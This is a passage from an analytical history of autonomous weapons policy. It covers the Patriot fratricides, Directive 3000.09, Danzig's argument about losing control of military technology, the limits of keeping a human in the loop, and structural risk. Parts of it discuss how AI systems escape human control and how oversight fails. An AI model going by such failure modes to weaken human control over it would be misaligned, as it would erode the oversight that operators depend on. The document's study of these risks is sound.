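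The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging him on information he did not have at the time. The standby order is perhaps the more instructive mistake, because the human step that commanders had added for safety worked only if everyone remembered that a routine command to get ready had become an order to fire.

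The Defense Science Board blamed several weaknesses. One was the crews' training to trust software in a largely automatic system. Psychologists call the resulting habit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine enemy missiles to engage. If friendly aircraft make *N* flights, the system wrongly engages a fraction *f* of them, and it also engages *M* real missiles, then the share of its engagements that hit its own side is

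*Nf* / (*Nf* + *M*).

With two mistakes in 41,000 flights, *f* is about one in 20,000, which might look excellent in a test report. But 2 of the 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Crews who had correctly learned that the software was nearly always right could make little use of that knowledge when an alarm appeared.

Another weakness was Mode IV, the radio system aircraft used to identify themselves as friendly. It "performed very poorly", which did not surprise the Board because the same thing had happened in many exercises. Its members wrote that they were puzzled why nobody had ever found the resolve to fix it.

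The two failures had different causes. The Army did not believe Hawley's warning about automatic mode, and he describes its trust in the system as naïve. This fits the foresight explanation. The people responsible for Mode IV left it in service after seeing it fail repeatedly, which fits the structural explanation, although the cause was institutional rather than rivalry. *Machine Failing* describes how this can happen. The Pentagon usually fixed a system's requirements, had a contractor build it, and let soldiers try it near the end, when changes were slow and expensive. Hawley recalled an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could have changed the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

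These accidents also suggest that designers cannot be relied on to protect even their own side. The accidents killed allied aircrew, and the Army asked Hawley's laboratory what had gone wrong only after those deaths, in 2004.

Fixing the problems took a long time. The Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, better links between air-defence systems, and more control for operators through new software, displays and training. It expected MEADS, a successor with better connections to other systems, to replace Patriot by about 2015. The Pentagon decided in 2011 not to buy MEADS, and set 2020 as the date for retiring Mode IV.

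### Machines with guns, and people deciding

The robots that worried the public in these years were much less autonomous than Patriot. The Predator drone began in the 1990s as an unarmed spy plane that could fly for about 24 hours. The US Air Force test-fired a missile from one in February 2001, and the United States was using armed Predators over Afghanistan by October. The aircraft could follow a set route on its own, but its crew looked for targets through the cameras, chose one, fired, and held a laser on the target until the missile hit.

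The military used the Predator before it had passed its tests. In 2001 the Pentagon's test office judged it neither effective nor suitable for operations, partly because it located targets poorly and coped badly with rain. Wallach (2013), in *Terminating the Terminator*, writes that Robert Gates, Defence Secretary from 2006 to 2011, later authorised new drones for Iraq and Afghanistan before testing was finished. Wallach, who wanted limits on autonomous weapons, gives no details, but the claim fits Gates's public argument in 2009 that such wars needed a 75 percent solution within months, whereas normal procurement aimed for 99 percent over years.

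This choice was defensible. Soldiers were dying from roadside bombs that a drone might have spotted, and a crew could work around many of a drone's faults. The drones also had very little autonomy, as Wallach acknowledges, so untested software was not selecting people to kill. But the decision shows that a test requirement may be set aside when a commander urgently needs equipment, and the same pressure would apply to a weapon that selected its own targets.

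Ground robots were armed gradually. *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* (Fleischman, 2015) summarises the history given by P. W. Singer, a political scientist and author of *Wired for War* (2009), a book on military robots. Soldiers in Iraq first used the PackBot, a small tracked robot, as mobile binoculars. Makers then added arms and grippers so that it could disarm bombs. Soldiers also sent robots to look for snipers, and a robot that had found one would obviously be more useful with a gun. Each addition protected somebody, so there was no clear moment to ask whether robots should be armed. American forces had few ground robots or drones in the 2003 invasion, but by 2011 they had about 12,000 ground robots and 7,000 drones.

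SWORDS was a bomb-disposal robot with a machine gun on top. A soldier drove it, aimed through its cameras and fired the gun by remote control. The robot could not search for targets or decide to shoot. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007, and there is no public record of anyone firing one in combat. In 2008 an Army official told a conference that the gun had moved when nobody intended it to. The manufacturer answered that such incidents had happened in testing, before the deployment, and that it had fixed the causes. The official also said that one serious accident could delay another attempt by ten or twenty years, which gave the Army a self-interested reason to be careful.

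South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the border with North Korea, came closer to an autonomous weapon. Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed it and had prototypes by 2006. It could detect a person by day at up to about four kilometres and track them. Because nobody was supposed to be in the demilitarised zone, it classified anyone there as an enemy and prompted them for a password. If the answer was wrong, it could sound an alarm or use a weapon.

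It is still unclear whether the gun could open fire without a person. Researchers at California Polytechnic State University reported in 2008 that it had a fully automatic mode, and several news organisations repeated this. A Samsung Techwin spokesman said in 2010 that it could watch automatically but not fire automatically. The company had an interest in saying so, and the South Korean government kept the details secret. The two statements could both be true if the gun was capable of automatic fire but the army had that function disabled.

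### What officers and engineers thought

The American military was reluctant to let machines make the decision to kill. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who has argued for a ban for decades, acknowledges this in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* When he first raised the subject, he recalls, military people angrily denied that anyone would consider it. For many years, he writes, they resisted autonomous weapons because they worried about legality, control and friendly fire. The armed forces cancelled or phased out several, including the CAPTOR mine and LOCAAS, a small cruise missile meant to circle over a battlefield and search for targets. In a 2013 poll by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, Americans opposed such weapons by about two to one, and military personnel were among the most opposed.

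The cancellations are weaker evidence than the officers' opinions, because most of the Soviet submarines that CAPTOR was designed to sink had gone, and weapons programmes often end for lack of money. The opinions are hard to reconcile with the idea that soldiers wanted killer robots and never considered what could go wrong. But the worries that Gubrud lists are about unlawful killing, accidents and control in battle. They don't include other countries copying the weapons or leaders becoming more willing to go to war.

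Singer interviewed soldiers, officials and the scientists who built military robots. The official position on lethal robots was that "humans must be kept in the loop". According to Fleischman, when Singer raised the matter in serious discussion, people looked away and changed the subject. They could probably see the practical problems as well as he could. A soldier might die because the robot had to wait for approval, an enemy could jam the link between robot and operator, and one operator could not properly supervise many robots at once. Each problem is an argument for letting the robot fire by itself, at least as a backup.

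In a 2010 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, "The Ethics of Killer Applications", Singer tried to explain why the subject was so hard to discuss. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers did not share a vocabulary. Money influenced who took part and what they studied, and much of the best-funded robotics research depended on the military. People also dismissed questions about future weapons as science fiction. The influence of money supports the structural explanation, because a researcher who depends on a military grant has a reason to keep doubts private. The dismissals fit the foresight explanation better, if they were sincere.

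Interviews cannot settle which mattered more. They can show that the designers had heard a question and found it uncomfortable, but an engineer who changes the subject may be afraid for his funding, bored, under orders, or unsure what he thinks. Singer also gives no count, so we cannot tell from his observation how common the reaction was. And what people say to a visiting author does not reliably predict what they would do if the incentives changed.

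### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used US Army funding to try to build robots that would obey the laws of war. He described a prototype in his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He thought such robots might eventually behave better than soldiers, because they would not shoot out of fear or revenge. He had evidence of soldiers' failings from a 2006 Army survey in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect.

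The "ethical governor" was software placed between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. It checked each proposed attack against a list of prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking cultural sites, and a list of obligations, such as an order to attack a particular enemy unit. The robot could fire only if the attack broke no prohibition and at least one obligation required it. If the attack passed, the software looked for the weapon and aiming point that would achieve the objective with the least harm to civilians, and blocked the attack if the expected harm was still too great. A separate component kept a score, which Arkin called guilt, that rose when an attack did more damage than the software had predicted. As the score rose, the robot lost access to its weapons.

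One of Arkin's simulations used a real case from 2006, in which an American drone filmed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. Officers held fire because the rules protected cemeteries. The simulated drone identified the fighters, found the cemetery on its list of prohibitions, and did not shoot.

Some critics doubted that this could work outside a simulation. The governor could apply a rule about civilians only if another part of the robot had correctly identified them. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued that weighing civilian deaths against military gain requires human judgment, and that people have a duty not to delegate it. Fleischman called the project an "ethical smoke-screen" that made the development of these weapons look legitimate.

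A different objection applies even if the software works perfectly. The governor checks one attack at a time, but many of the effects that worry critics could occur even if every attack were lawful. A government that can send robots instead of its own citizens may go to war more often. Singer made this point by quoting the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, who was glad that war was so horrible because people might otherwise grow fond of it. Other countries could also copy the robot and leave out the governor, and whoever writes the lists could use the robots against his own people.

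In a 2010 article, Arkin listed several of these objections himself, including that autonomous robots could lower the threshold for war and that the technology could spread to other countries and terrorists. He correctly noted that many of the objections were not unique to autonomous robots, but that does not make them less serious. His project was not designed to deal with these wider effects, although he had foreseen them.

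### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, the Deputy Secretary of Defence, signed Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published a report on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) calls the directive the first policy on such weapons announced by any country. Wallach read the directive as an attempt to calm the public and head off restrictions. The Pentagon cannot have written it in response to the report in only two days, but it may still have wanted to pre-empt its critics.

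The stated aim of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It defines failure broadly, including human error, confusing controls, jamming, hacking and unexpected situations on the battlefield, so the loss of the F-18 would count even if every component had worked as its maker intended.

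The best-known clause requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The US government explained in 2018 that the right level varies with the weapon and the circumstances. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing when and where to release a weapon, without approving each target it attacks.

Several clauses deal with problems that had already killed people:

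- Testers must try weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. When programmers change the software, testers must check that the safety features still work.
- A weapon must finish an attack within the time its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator.
- Controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show what the system is doing, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries had needed exactly this.
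- If an armed drone or robot with semi-autonomous weapons loses its radio link, it must not choose new targets by itself. This rules out the emergency backup that Singer's interviewees had found so hard to discuss.

The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a proposed autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They must confirm that the design leaves room for human judgment and guards against failure and tampering, and that lawyers have reviewed it. If the military need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary can waive everything except the legal review.

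The directive exempts three kinds of weapon from the senior review: semi-autonomous weapons; supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they do not select humans as targets; and weapons that apply non-lethal, non-physical force to equipment, such as some jammers. It does not cover cyber weapons or mines. The defensive exemption makes sense for guns like Phalanx, but a new weapon like Patriot, guarding a base, could also qualify. Such a weapon would still be subject to the rules on testing and controls, but three senior officials would not have to review it.

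Gubrud saw a larger gap in the definition of semi-autonomous. His example was the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which uses its own computers to tell enemy ships from civilian ones. The Pentagon counted it as semi-autonomous because a person had selected the target, even though the missile had to work out which signals came from that target. He concluded that it was unclear whether the policy prevented anything. His conclusion probably goes too far, because a weapon like LOCAAS, sent to hunt for any tank in an area, would have needed the review.

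### What the officials did not have to ask

None of the checks requires the reviewing officials to consider how rivals would respond, whether a weapon would make war politically easier to start, or how it might help somebody seize power. The directive comes closest to addressing the spread of weapons in a clause that sends foreign sales through existing export procedures. Those procedures cover what the United States sells, but not designs that others copy or weapons they build in response. The directive repeatedly mentions "loss of control", but in its main policy clause the phrase means loss "to unauthorized parties", such as hackers.

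There is an innocent explanation for this omission. A rule about buying weapons does not have to cover all of a country's foreign policy, and the under secretary for policy could raise such questions without being told to. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive in 2023, defended another omission in this way, telling DefenseScoop that other policies already governed cyber weapons. It is harder to name a policy that required anyone to assess the risk of an arms race before approving a weapon. Wallach thought the directive might encourage such a race, and pointed out that even if the Pentagon controlled its own weapons, other countries and armed groups might not. The drafters could have known of that risk and still left it out, because their job was to prevent unintended attacks by American weapons.

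The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. It cited advances in technology, changes in its own organisation and a changed security environment, and said that the core remained the same, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first version, shows in his clause-by-clause commentary, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), that the revision tightened some rules and loosened others.

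| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons work as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant limits |
| Changes to an approved weapon | New tests | New tests, and a new senior review if the change is substantial |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Protect bases and vehicles with people in them | May also protect uncrewed vehicles, and need not be at the base they defend |
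| Who can ask for a waiver | The three reviewing officials together | Any one of the officials |
| Legal review under a waiver | Explicitly protected | Not mentioned in the waiver clause, though another clause requires legal reviews |

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept the phrase about appropriate human judgment. Scharre considers its definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification. The definition separates a particular formation from a general type of target, as the chair in Geneva later did. The document also requires that the right people be able to understand and audit the technology, and that operators be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Reviewing officials must now check that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. To "minimise" failures now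 means to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission.

A new working group helps the services find out whether a weapon needs review, and procurement staff must record the answer. Scharre notes that it had previously been unclear where an office should go to start the process. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a policy, but called the new version an inadequate response to the security risks. The revised checks examine more thoroughly whether a weapon will hit the wrong target, but officials still do not have to consider what other countries will build in response to it.

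## 2013 to 2018: insiders argue that superiority is not security

By 2013 many people in Washington worried about what other countries would build. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States used guided weapons on a scale no other country could match, and the ground fighting was over in 100 hours. Twenty years later, China and Russia had guided missiles that could reach the airfields, ports and carriers American forces would need in a war. In *Game Changers*, Brimley, FitzGerald and Sayler (2013) warned that the rapid spread of advanced technology could erode the American lead, and urged the government to do more to keep it.

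### The third offset

In November 2014 Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the effort that became known as the third offset. An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an opponent's advantage, usually in numbers. The United States had relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army in the 1950s, and on stealth aircraft, sensors and guided weapons from the 1970s. This time it would rely mainly on artificial intelligence and autonomy.

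Robert Work, Deputy Secretary of Defence from 2014 to 2017, led the third offset. He expected battles in which missiles would arrive in salvos while hackers attacked the networks, leaving people too little time to make sense of events. Machines would sort the information, suggest options, and manage groups of uncrewed vehicles under human command. The Pentagon planned to spend about $18 billion on the effort over five years, only part of it on autonomous systems.

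Two prototypes illustrate what the Pentagon wanted. In 2016 DARPA launched Sea Hunter, a 40-metre uncrewed ship designed to follow submarines for months at a time. That October, three fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones, each small enough to hold in one hand, which flew in formation and adjusted to one another without a leader. Neither prototype carried weapons, so nobody yet had to decide who would choose the targets.

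According to CNA (2017), a research centre that advises the US Navy, the American military bought equipment slowly and had long struggled to make its advanced systems work together, which increased the risk of killing friendly troops and civilians. The Patriot batteries' unreliable method of recognising friendly aircraft had been one such problem. CNA warned that autonomous systems could make these problems worse.

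Work said at a public event in Washington in March 2016 that the United States would not let a machine decide to kill. He said it would delegate decisions only where events moved faster than people could react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how best to compete. In July 2017 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life. He also warned against releasing robots that nobody knew how to control.

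So the Pentagon's leaders had thought about loss of control, at least in general terms. Work's remark fits the structural explanation well, because he accepted the case for restraint but thought a rival might force the United States to reconsider. However, he was predicting what the country might do, and Directive 3000.09 did not change while he was in office.

### Project Maven

In April 2017 Work set up Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone video, because the military was recording far more footage than its analysts could watch. The software was meant to pick out objects, such as vehicles, for a person to examine. It helped find and identify objects, which are early steps in an attack, but did not select or strike targets.

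Google supplied some of the technology for Maven. After its role became public in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and around a dozen resigned. The protest led Google to say in June that it would not renew the contract. Google then published principles that ruled out work on weapons but allowed other military work. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies.

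EFF, a digital rights group, responded to Google's announcement with a paper for military planners. The group warned that opponents could fool or hack machine-learning systems, that systems trained by trial and error could interact unpredictably, and that automation could escalate a conflict. These were dangers to the military's own operations. A former Navy Secretary had just made a similar but broader argument.

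### Danzig's argument

Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy from 1998 to 2001, wrote CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), which came out in the same week that Google told its staff about the contract. A grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about risks from advanced AI, allowed him to write it, and the foundation later gave CNAS another $400,352 so that he could take the argument to officials.

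According to CNAS, Danzig accepts that technological superiority is an appropriate priority for the United States. What he disputes is that superiority amounts to security. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The main reason for seeking superiority is to deter attacks. Deterrence influences people who are deciding whether to attack, so it does nothing to prevent accidents.
2. The new military technologies are complex, opaque and novel, and they interact with one another. Technologies like this produce accidents, effects that nobody designed, and openings for sabotage.
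3. Other countries and groups soon acquire an innovation, and many of them will have lower safety standards and spend less on safety.
4. The pursuit of superiority should therefore be expected to increase the risk that somebody loses control of a dangerous technology.

Danzig's term "loss of control" covers stolen computer viruses and escaped pathogens as well as misbehaving machines. He expects the American national security establishment to lose control of its creations several times and in several ways.

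Danzig draws his evidence from experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) combines an interview with him and cases from other sources. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would play no part in the reaction. The fallout contaminated more than 600 people. The Air Force also accidentally dropped two nuclear bombs on North Carolina, but neither detonated.

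The aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot switched off and returned control to the pilots. They recognised the sensor failure within eleven seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally, but then misread their instruments and stalled it. The fault was minor, and the danger came from suddenly handing control to pilots who did not understand what the machine was doing.

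Danzig cites the start of the First World War as a case of a whole system escaping control. Railways, telegraphs and mass mobilisation let countries field huge armies quickly, so each government feared mobilising second. When the German emperor asked whether he could fight Russia without attacking France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. A human was in the loop in that the emperor gave the order, but his staff had left him no usable alternative.

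### Doubts about the human in the loop

Pentagon officials often answer fears about military AI by promising that a person will make the final decision. Danzig considers this safeguard "of little and declining benefit". A modern commander learns about the battle mainly from screens, and the computers that gather and combine the data also produce the recommendation, so the commander is not an independent check on those computers.

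Breaking Defense gives the example of software that wrongly blames Russia for a North Korean attack on the American power grid. A president could deliberate carefully and still retaliate against the wrong country. In other cases there may be no time to check, or the operators may be newly trained 18-year-olds working with officers who change jobs before they become experts. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) adds that people who rely on automation may lose the skills they need to take over from it.

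Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 is the obvious counterexample to Danzig's claim. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, argues that an officer who simply trusted the system might have caused a nuclear war. But Petrov could check the satellites against ground radar, so his case supports a narrower version of Danzig's claim, that a human helps when he has time and another source of information. NTI (2025), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, later wrote, more moderately, that human involvement in nuclear decisions may be necessary but insufficient.

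### One flaw in every copy

Paul Scharre, who ran the CNAS programme that hosted the launch of Danzig's report, had more confidence in the human operator. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) assumed for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon worked lawfully in most conditions, and asked what would happen when it failed.

Scharre argued that a human operator may not prevent a failure, since the operator may discover it only when the weapon hits the wrong thing, but can stop the next attack. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do before somebody corrects it. This depends on the type of weapon and target, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long correction takes. Militaries also have to add up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in use, because they probably all contain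 the same flaw.

A simplified version of his idea counts only the wrong attacks. If *n* identical weapons have the same flaw, each carries *m* missiles and fires *r* of them an hour, and people need *t* hours to stop them, the number of wrong attacks could reach

*n* × min(*m*, *rt*).

Suppose a software update makes 50 radar-hunting drones mistake civilian radars for military ones. Each drone has four missiles and fires one an hour. Without a link to an operator, the drones could make 200 wrong attacks. A supervisor who needs two hours to notice the error and recall them would limit this to 100. A person who has to approve every attack might stop after one or two.

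Something similar has happened without any weapons being fired. Scharre describes how the onboard computers of eight F-22 fighters all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testers had missed the fault, although they knew where the date line was. Eight pilots would have been very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

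Better programming reduces the number of flaws in a large system but will not remove them all. Scharre quotes an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and best results of 0.1 to 0.5. Even at those best rates, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines would contain at least 2,000 errors, though most would probably be harmless. NASA eliminated errors from the space shuttle's software, but that had only about 500,000 lines and needed teams of engineers to check it.

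Autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than people and still be more likely to start a war. If, over a thousand missions, human operators approved 300 wrong attacks, one at a time, and an autonomous fleet made 200, all on one mission, the fleet would have the better average. But 200 strikes on a neighbour's radars in one night could start a war that 300 scattered mistakes would not.

Human error also differs less from machine error than it seems to. People trained by the same organisation can all make the same mistake. The Army, for example, taught its Patriot crews to trust the computer. Once engineers find a software fault, they can correct it in every copy, whereas retraining thousands of soldiers takes much longer. Scharre's point is strongest when a flaw first appears in combat and the weapons can do great damage before anyone understands what is happening.

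### Normal accidents and carrier flight decks

Scharre and Danzig both expect some failures even from careful organisations. The underlying theory is the sociologist Charles Perrow's, whose 1984 book *Normal Accidents* grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Other readings suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

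Perrow explained accidents like this by two properties. In a *complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee or even see at the time. In a *tightly coupled* system, one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little slack for recovery. When a system has both properties, small faults will eventually combine into a serious accident, which is why Perrow calls such accidents normal. Extra safety devices may not solve the problem, because they add more parts that can interact. Perrow also saw a conflict in how to manage these systems, since tight coupling calls for central control and drilled responses, while complexity calls for operators at the scene who can improvise.

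In August 2017, the US Navy had an accident that seems to fit this argument. The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had been dividing the steering and engine controls between two touchscreen stations. They moved the steering to the wrong station without noticing, and the helmsman thought he had lost steering. They then slowed only one of the two propellers, which made the ship turn harder. In 2024, *Machine Failing* reported that navies still relied on navigation software like the *McCain*'s, and warned that an accident at sea was one of the most likely triggers of a war between the United States and China.

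But the official investigators mainly blamed poor training, procedures and oversight by the Navy. Believers in high-reliability organisations would see it the same way. In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. One was the flight deck of an aircraft carrier, where very young sailors move fuel, bombs and jets around a small space while aircraft land about a minute apart.

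These crews train constantly, check one another's work, and let the person who knows most make urgent decisions, whatever his rank. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. When a sailor on one carrier reported losing a tool on the deck, officers sent the airborne planes to other bases, and they commended him the next day. Naval aviation had more than 50 major accidents per 100,000 flight hours in the early 1950s and roughly two by the 1990s, even though its aircraft had become more complex.

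The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the high-reliability theory to do better, but found a long series of dangerous incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

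Flight decks show that good organisation can greatly reduce accidents, but autonomous weapons would lack much of what makes flight decks safe. Crews practise landings thousands of times in nearly the conditions they will face in war, whereas nobody can rehearse against tactics that an enemy has kept secret. Safety on the deck also depends on many people who can see trouble and call a halt, and with an autonomous weapon fewer people would be in a position to do so when needed.

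Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, suggests a different solution in the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, which is to remove unnecessary complexity from the most crucial nuclear systems and keep out technology whose safety nobody can assure. She thinks poor management contributes to accidents as much as technical flaws do, so simpler systems would not be enough. She also doubts that the Pentagon would accept them.

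### What the argument can support

Danzig's claim that deterrence does not prevent accidents is nearly true by definition, though fear of retaliation can make governments more careful. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents, partly because each feared the other might mistake an accident for an attack. Deterrence also keeps forces ready to fire, which creates more chances for accidents.

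There is plenty of evidence that complex military technology fails in unexpected ways. Predictions of how often AI weapons will do so rely on analogies, which support different conclusions. Nuclear weapons had many near misses, but flying became much safer as automation increased. Aviation investigators publish what went wrong, and other airlines learn from it. Weapons designers often lack this advantage. Danzig complains that national security officials tend to hide such problems and avoid outsiders who might cause trouble.

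The spread of technology also varies more than Danzig allows when he writes that it "almost invariably closely follows" innovation. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, but China's first stealth aircraft came about three decades after the first American one. The Stimson Center explains that earlier offsets depended on expensive, secret government programmes that others found hard to copy. Danzig's claim fits software and small drones much better. In 2017, criminals and governments used stolen American hacking tools in attacks that spread around the world within weeks of the tools' publication.

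He offers less support for the view that later users will be less careful. The view is plausible, since a poorer military may well spend less on testing. But such a military may also buy fewer and simpler weapons, and the United States, with the best-funded military in the world, had shot down friendly aircraft and an airliner.

Even if every premise is correct, the conclusion addresses only one of superiority's effects on security. Superiority may prevent attacks while also causing accidents, and whether it makes a country safer depends on which effect is larger. Danzig admits that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of losing control. The long absence of an accidental nuclear war helps little, because it is consistent with annual risks that differ tenfold. If the risk had been 1 percent a year, the world would still have had an even chance of getting through the 69 years between the first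 Soviet test and his report without such a war, since 0.99<sup>69</sup> ≈ 0.5. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance would have been 93 percent.

His argument therefore cannot show that the United States would be safer with weaker technology, and he does not claim that it would. But it is a good reason to prepare for accidents, even though nobody knows how often they will happen, especially where the preparation is cheap or would also help after an attack.

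Danzig wants the military to plan for accidents as well as attacks, and designers to limit the damage from a failure and make recovery easier. He insists that they do this at the start, because computer networks have shown how hard it is to add protection once people depend on a technology. He also recommends red teams (outsiders whose job is to find what could go wrong) and built-in off switches. As an example of an off switch, he cites Stuxnet, a virus that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and was programmed to stop spreading on a set date. The example is mixed, because the virus had already infected computers far outside Iran and anybody could study its code.

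Danzig's hardest recommendation is to work with opponents on reporting systems, common emergency plans, shared controls and treaties. A critic on the cybersecurity blog that published *When is a "Search" minus the Quantum Theory, for Law Professors* (2018) agreed with him about the human in the loop but objected that countries were in a race and could not slow it down. He pointed out that a camera drone is almost identical to a military one. This is a serious objection to banning the technology, but a weaker one to Danzig's proposals, which do not require anyone to slow down. Cold War rivals set up hotlines and inspections, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today instead of the dozens that many experts expected in the 1960s.

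At least one American agency, IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence services, was already considering long-run consequences. Danzig reproduced a checklist for new programmes from its director, Jason Matheny. It covered how long a rival country or a terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon, and whether the United States would regret developing it if somebody stole or copied it. It also covered how foreign intelligence might misinterpret the programme, and whether defences could be developed first. Directive 3000.09 required no such questions. But the checklist set no threshold for rejecting a programme, so a manager could predict that terrorists would copy a technology within two years and still go ahead.

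## 2019 to 2021: whether rivalry or misjudgement explains the priorities

IARPA's checklist could alert a manager to a danger without giving him a reason to act on it. Some scholars think this is normal in military AI, because whoever holds back falls behind competitors. Others blame wishful thinking, or organisations that never study certain dangers. Much of the argument about rivalry dates from 2019 to 2021, but it builds on a mathematical model from 2013. The best evidence about misjudgement comes from older weapons.

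### Accidents, misuse and structure

Writers often divide the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which somebody uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division concentrates on the last step before the harm, and so leads governments to look for a careless engineer or a malicious user when the cause may lie much further back. They proposed a third category, structural risk, for cases in which a technology changes people's circumstances so that competent and well-meaning decisions produce a bad result.

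A risk is structural when the danger would have been much the same even if a single person or government had behaved better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the snow.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side having some weapons that would survive an attack. If AI became good enough at analysing sensor data to find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, a government might fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might involve no autonomous weapons and no malfunction, but AI would still have made it more likely. They say it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

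Circumstances also affect how people build AI. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. The engineers also wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

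The federal investigators' final report, published nine months after the article, complicates this account. The software had classified the woman as several kinds of object in turn, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. So the engineers had both given in to commercial pressure and failed to anticipate something ordinary. Most accidents probably have both kinds of cause, which makes structural risk more useful as a question to ask about a case than as a category to put it in.

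Only the Uber example bears directly on the priorities of weapons designers, because it is about why people accept a danger, while the nuclear example is about the danger itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a military parallel in Robert Work's worry about competitors who are more willing to delegate decisions to machines. A legislature can impose the same safety rules on Uber and its competitors, but states have no such authority above them and would have to agree on rules themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that states have sometimes managed this, citing the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

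### Speed and the security dilemma

Speed is the advantage that appears most often in these arguments. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Michael Horowitz warns that fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner but can also make it lose sooner. He thought autonomy in conventional forces could pose a large risk to stability in a crisis. A government that might lose a war in a few hours has a motive to attack first, or to let its machines respond without waiting for orders, and its rival knows this.

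Horowitz also expected the leaders least confident that their nuclear weapons would survive an attack to be the most likely to automate them. If he is right, the riskiest systems will tend to belong to the governments that feel weakest, and warnings about false alarms may not dissuade them. Automation can shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, but *A Stable Nuclear Future*, which Horowitz wrote with Paul Scharre and another colleague, argues that autonomous systems could also give them more time if militaries use the systems properly.

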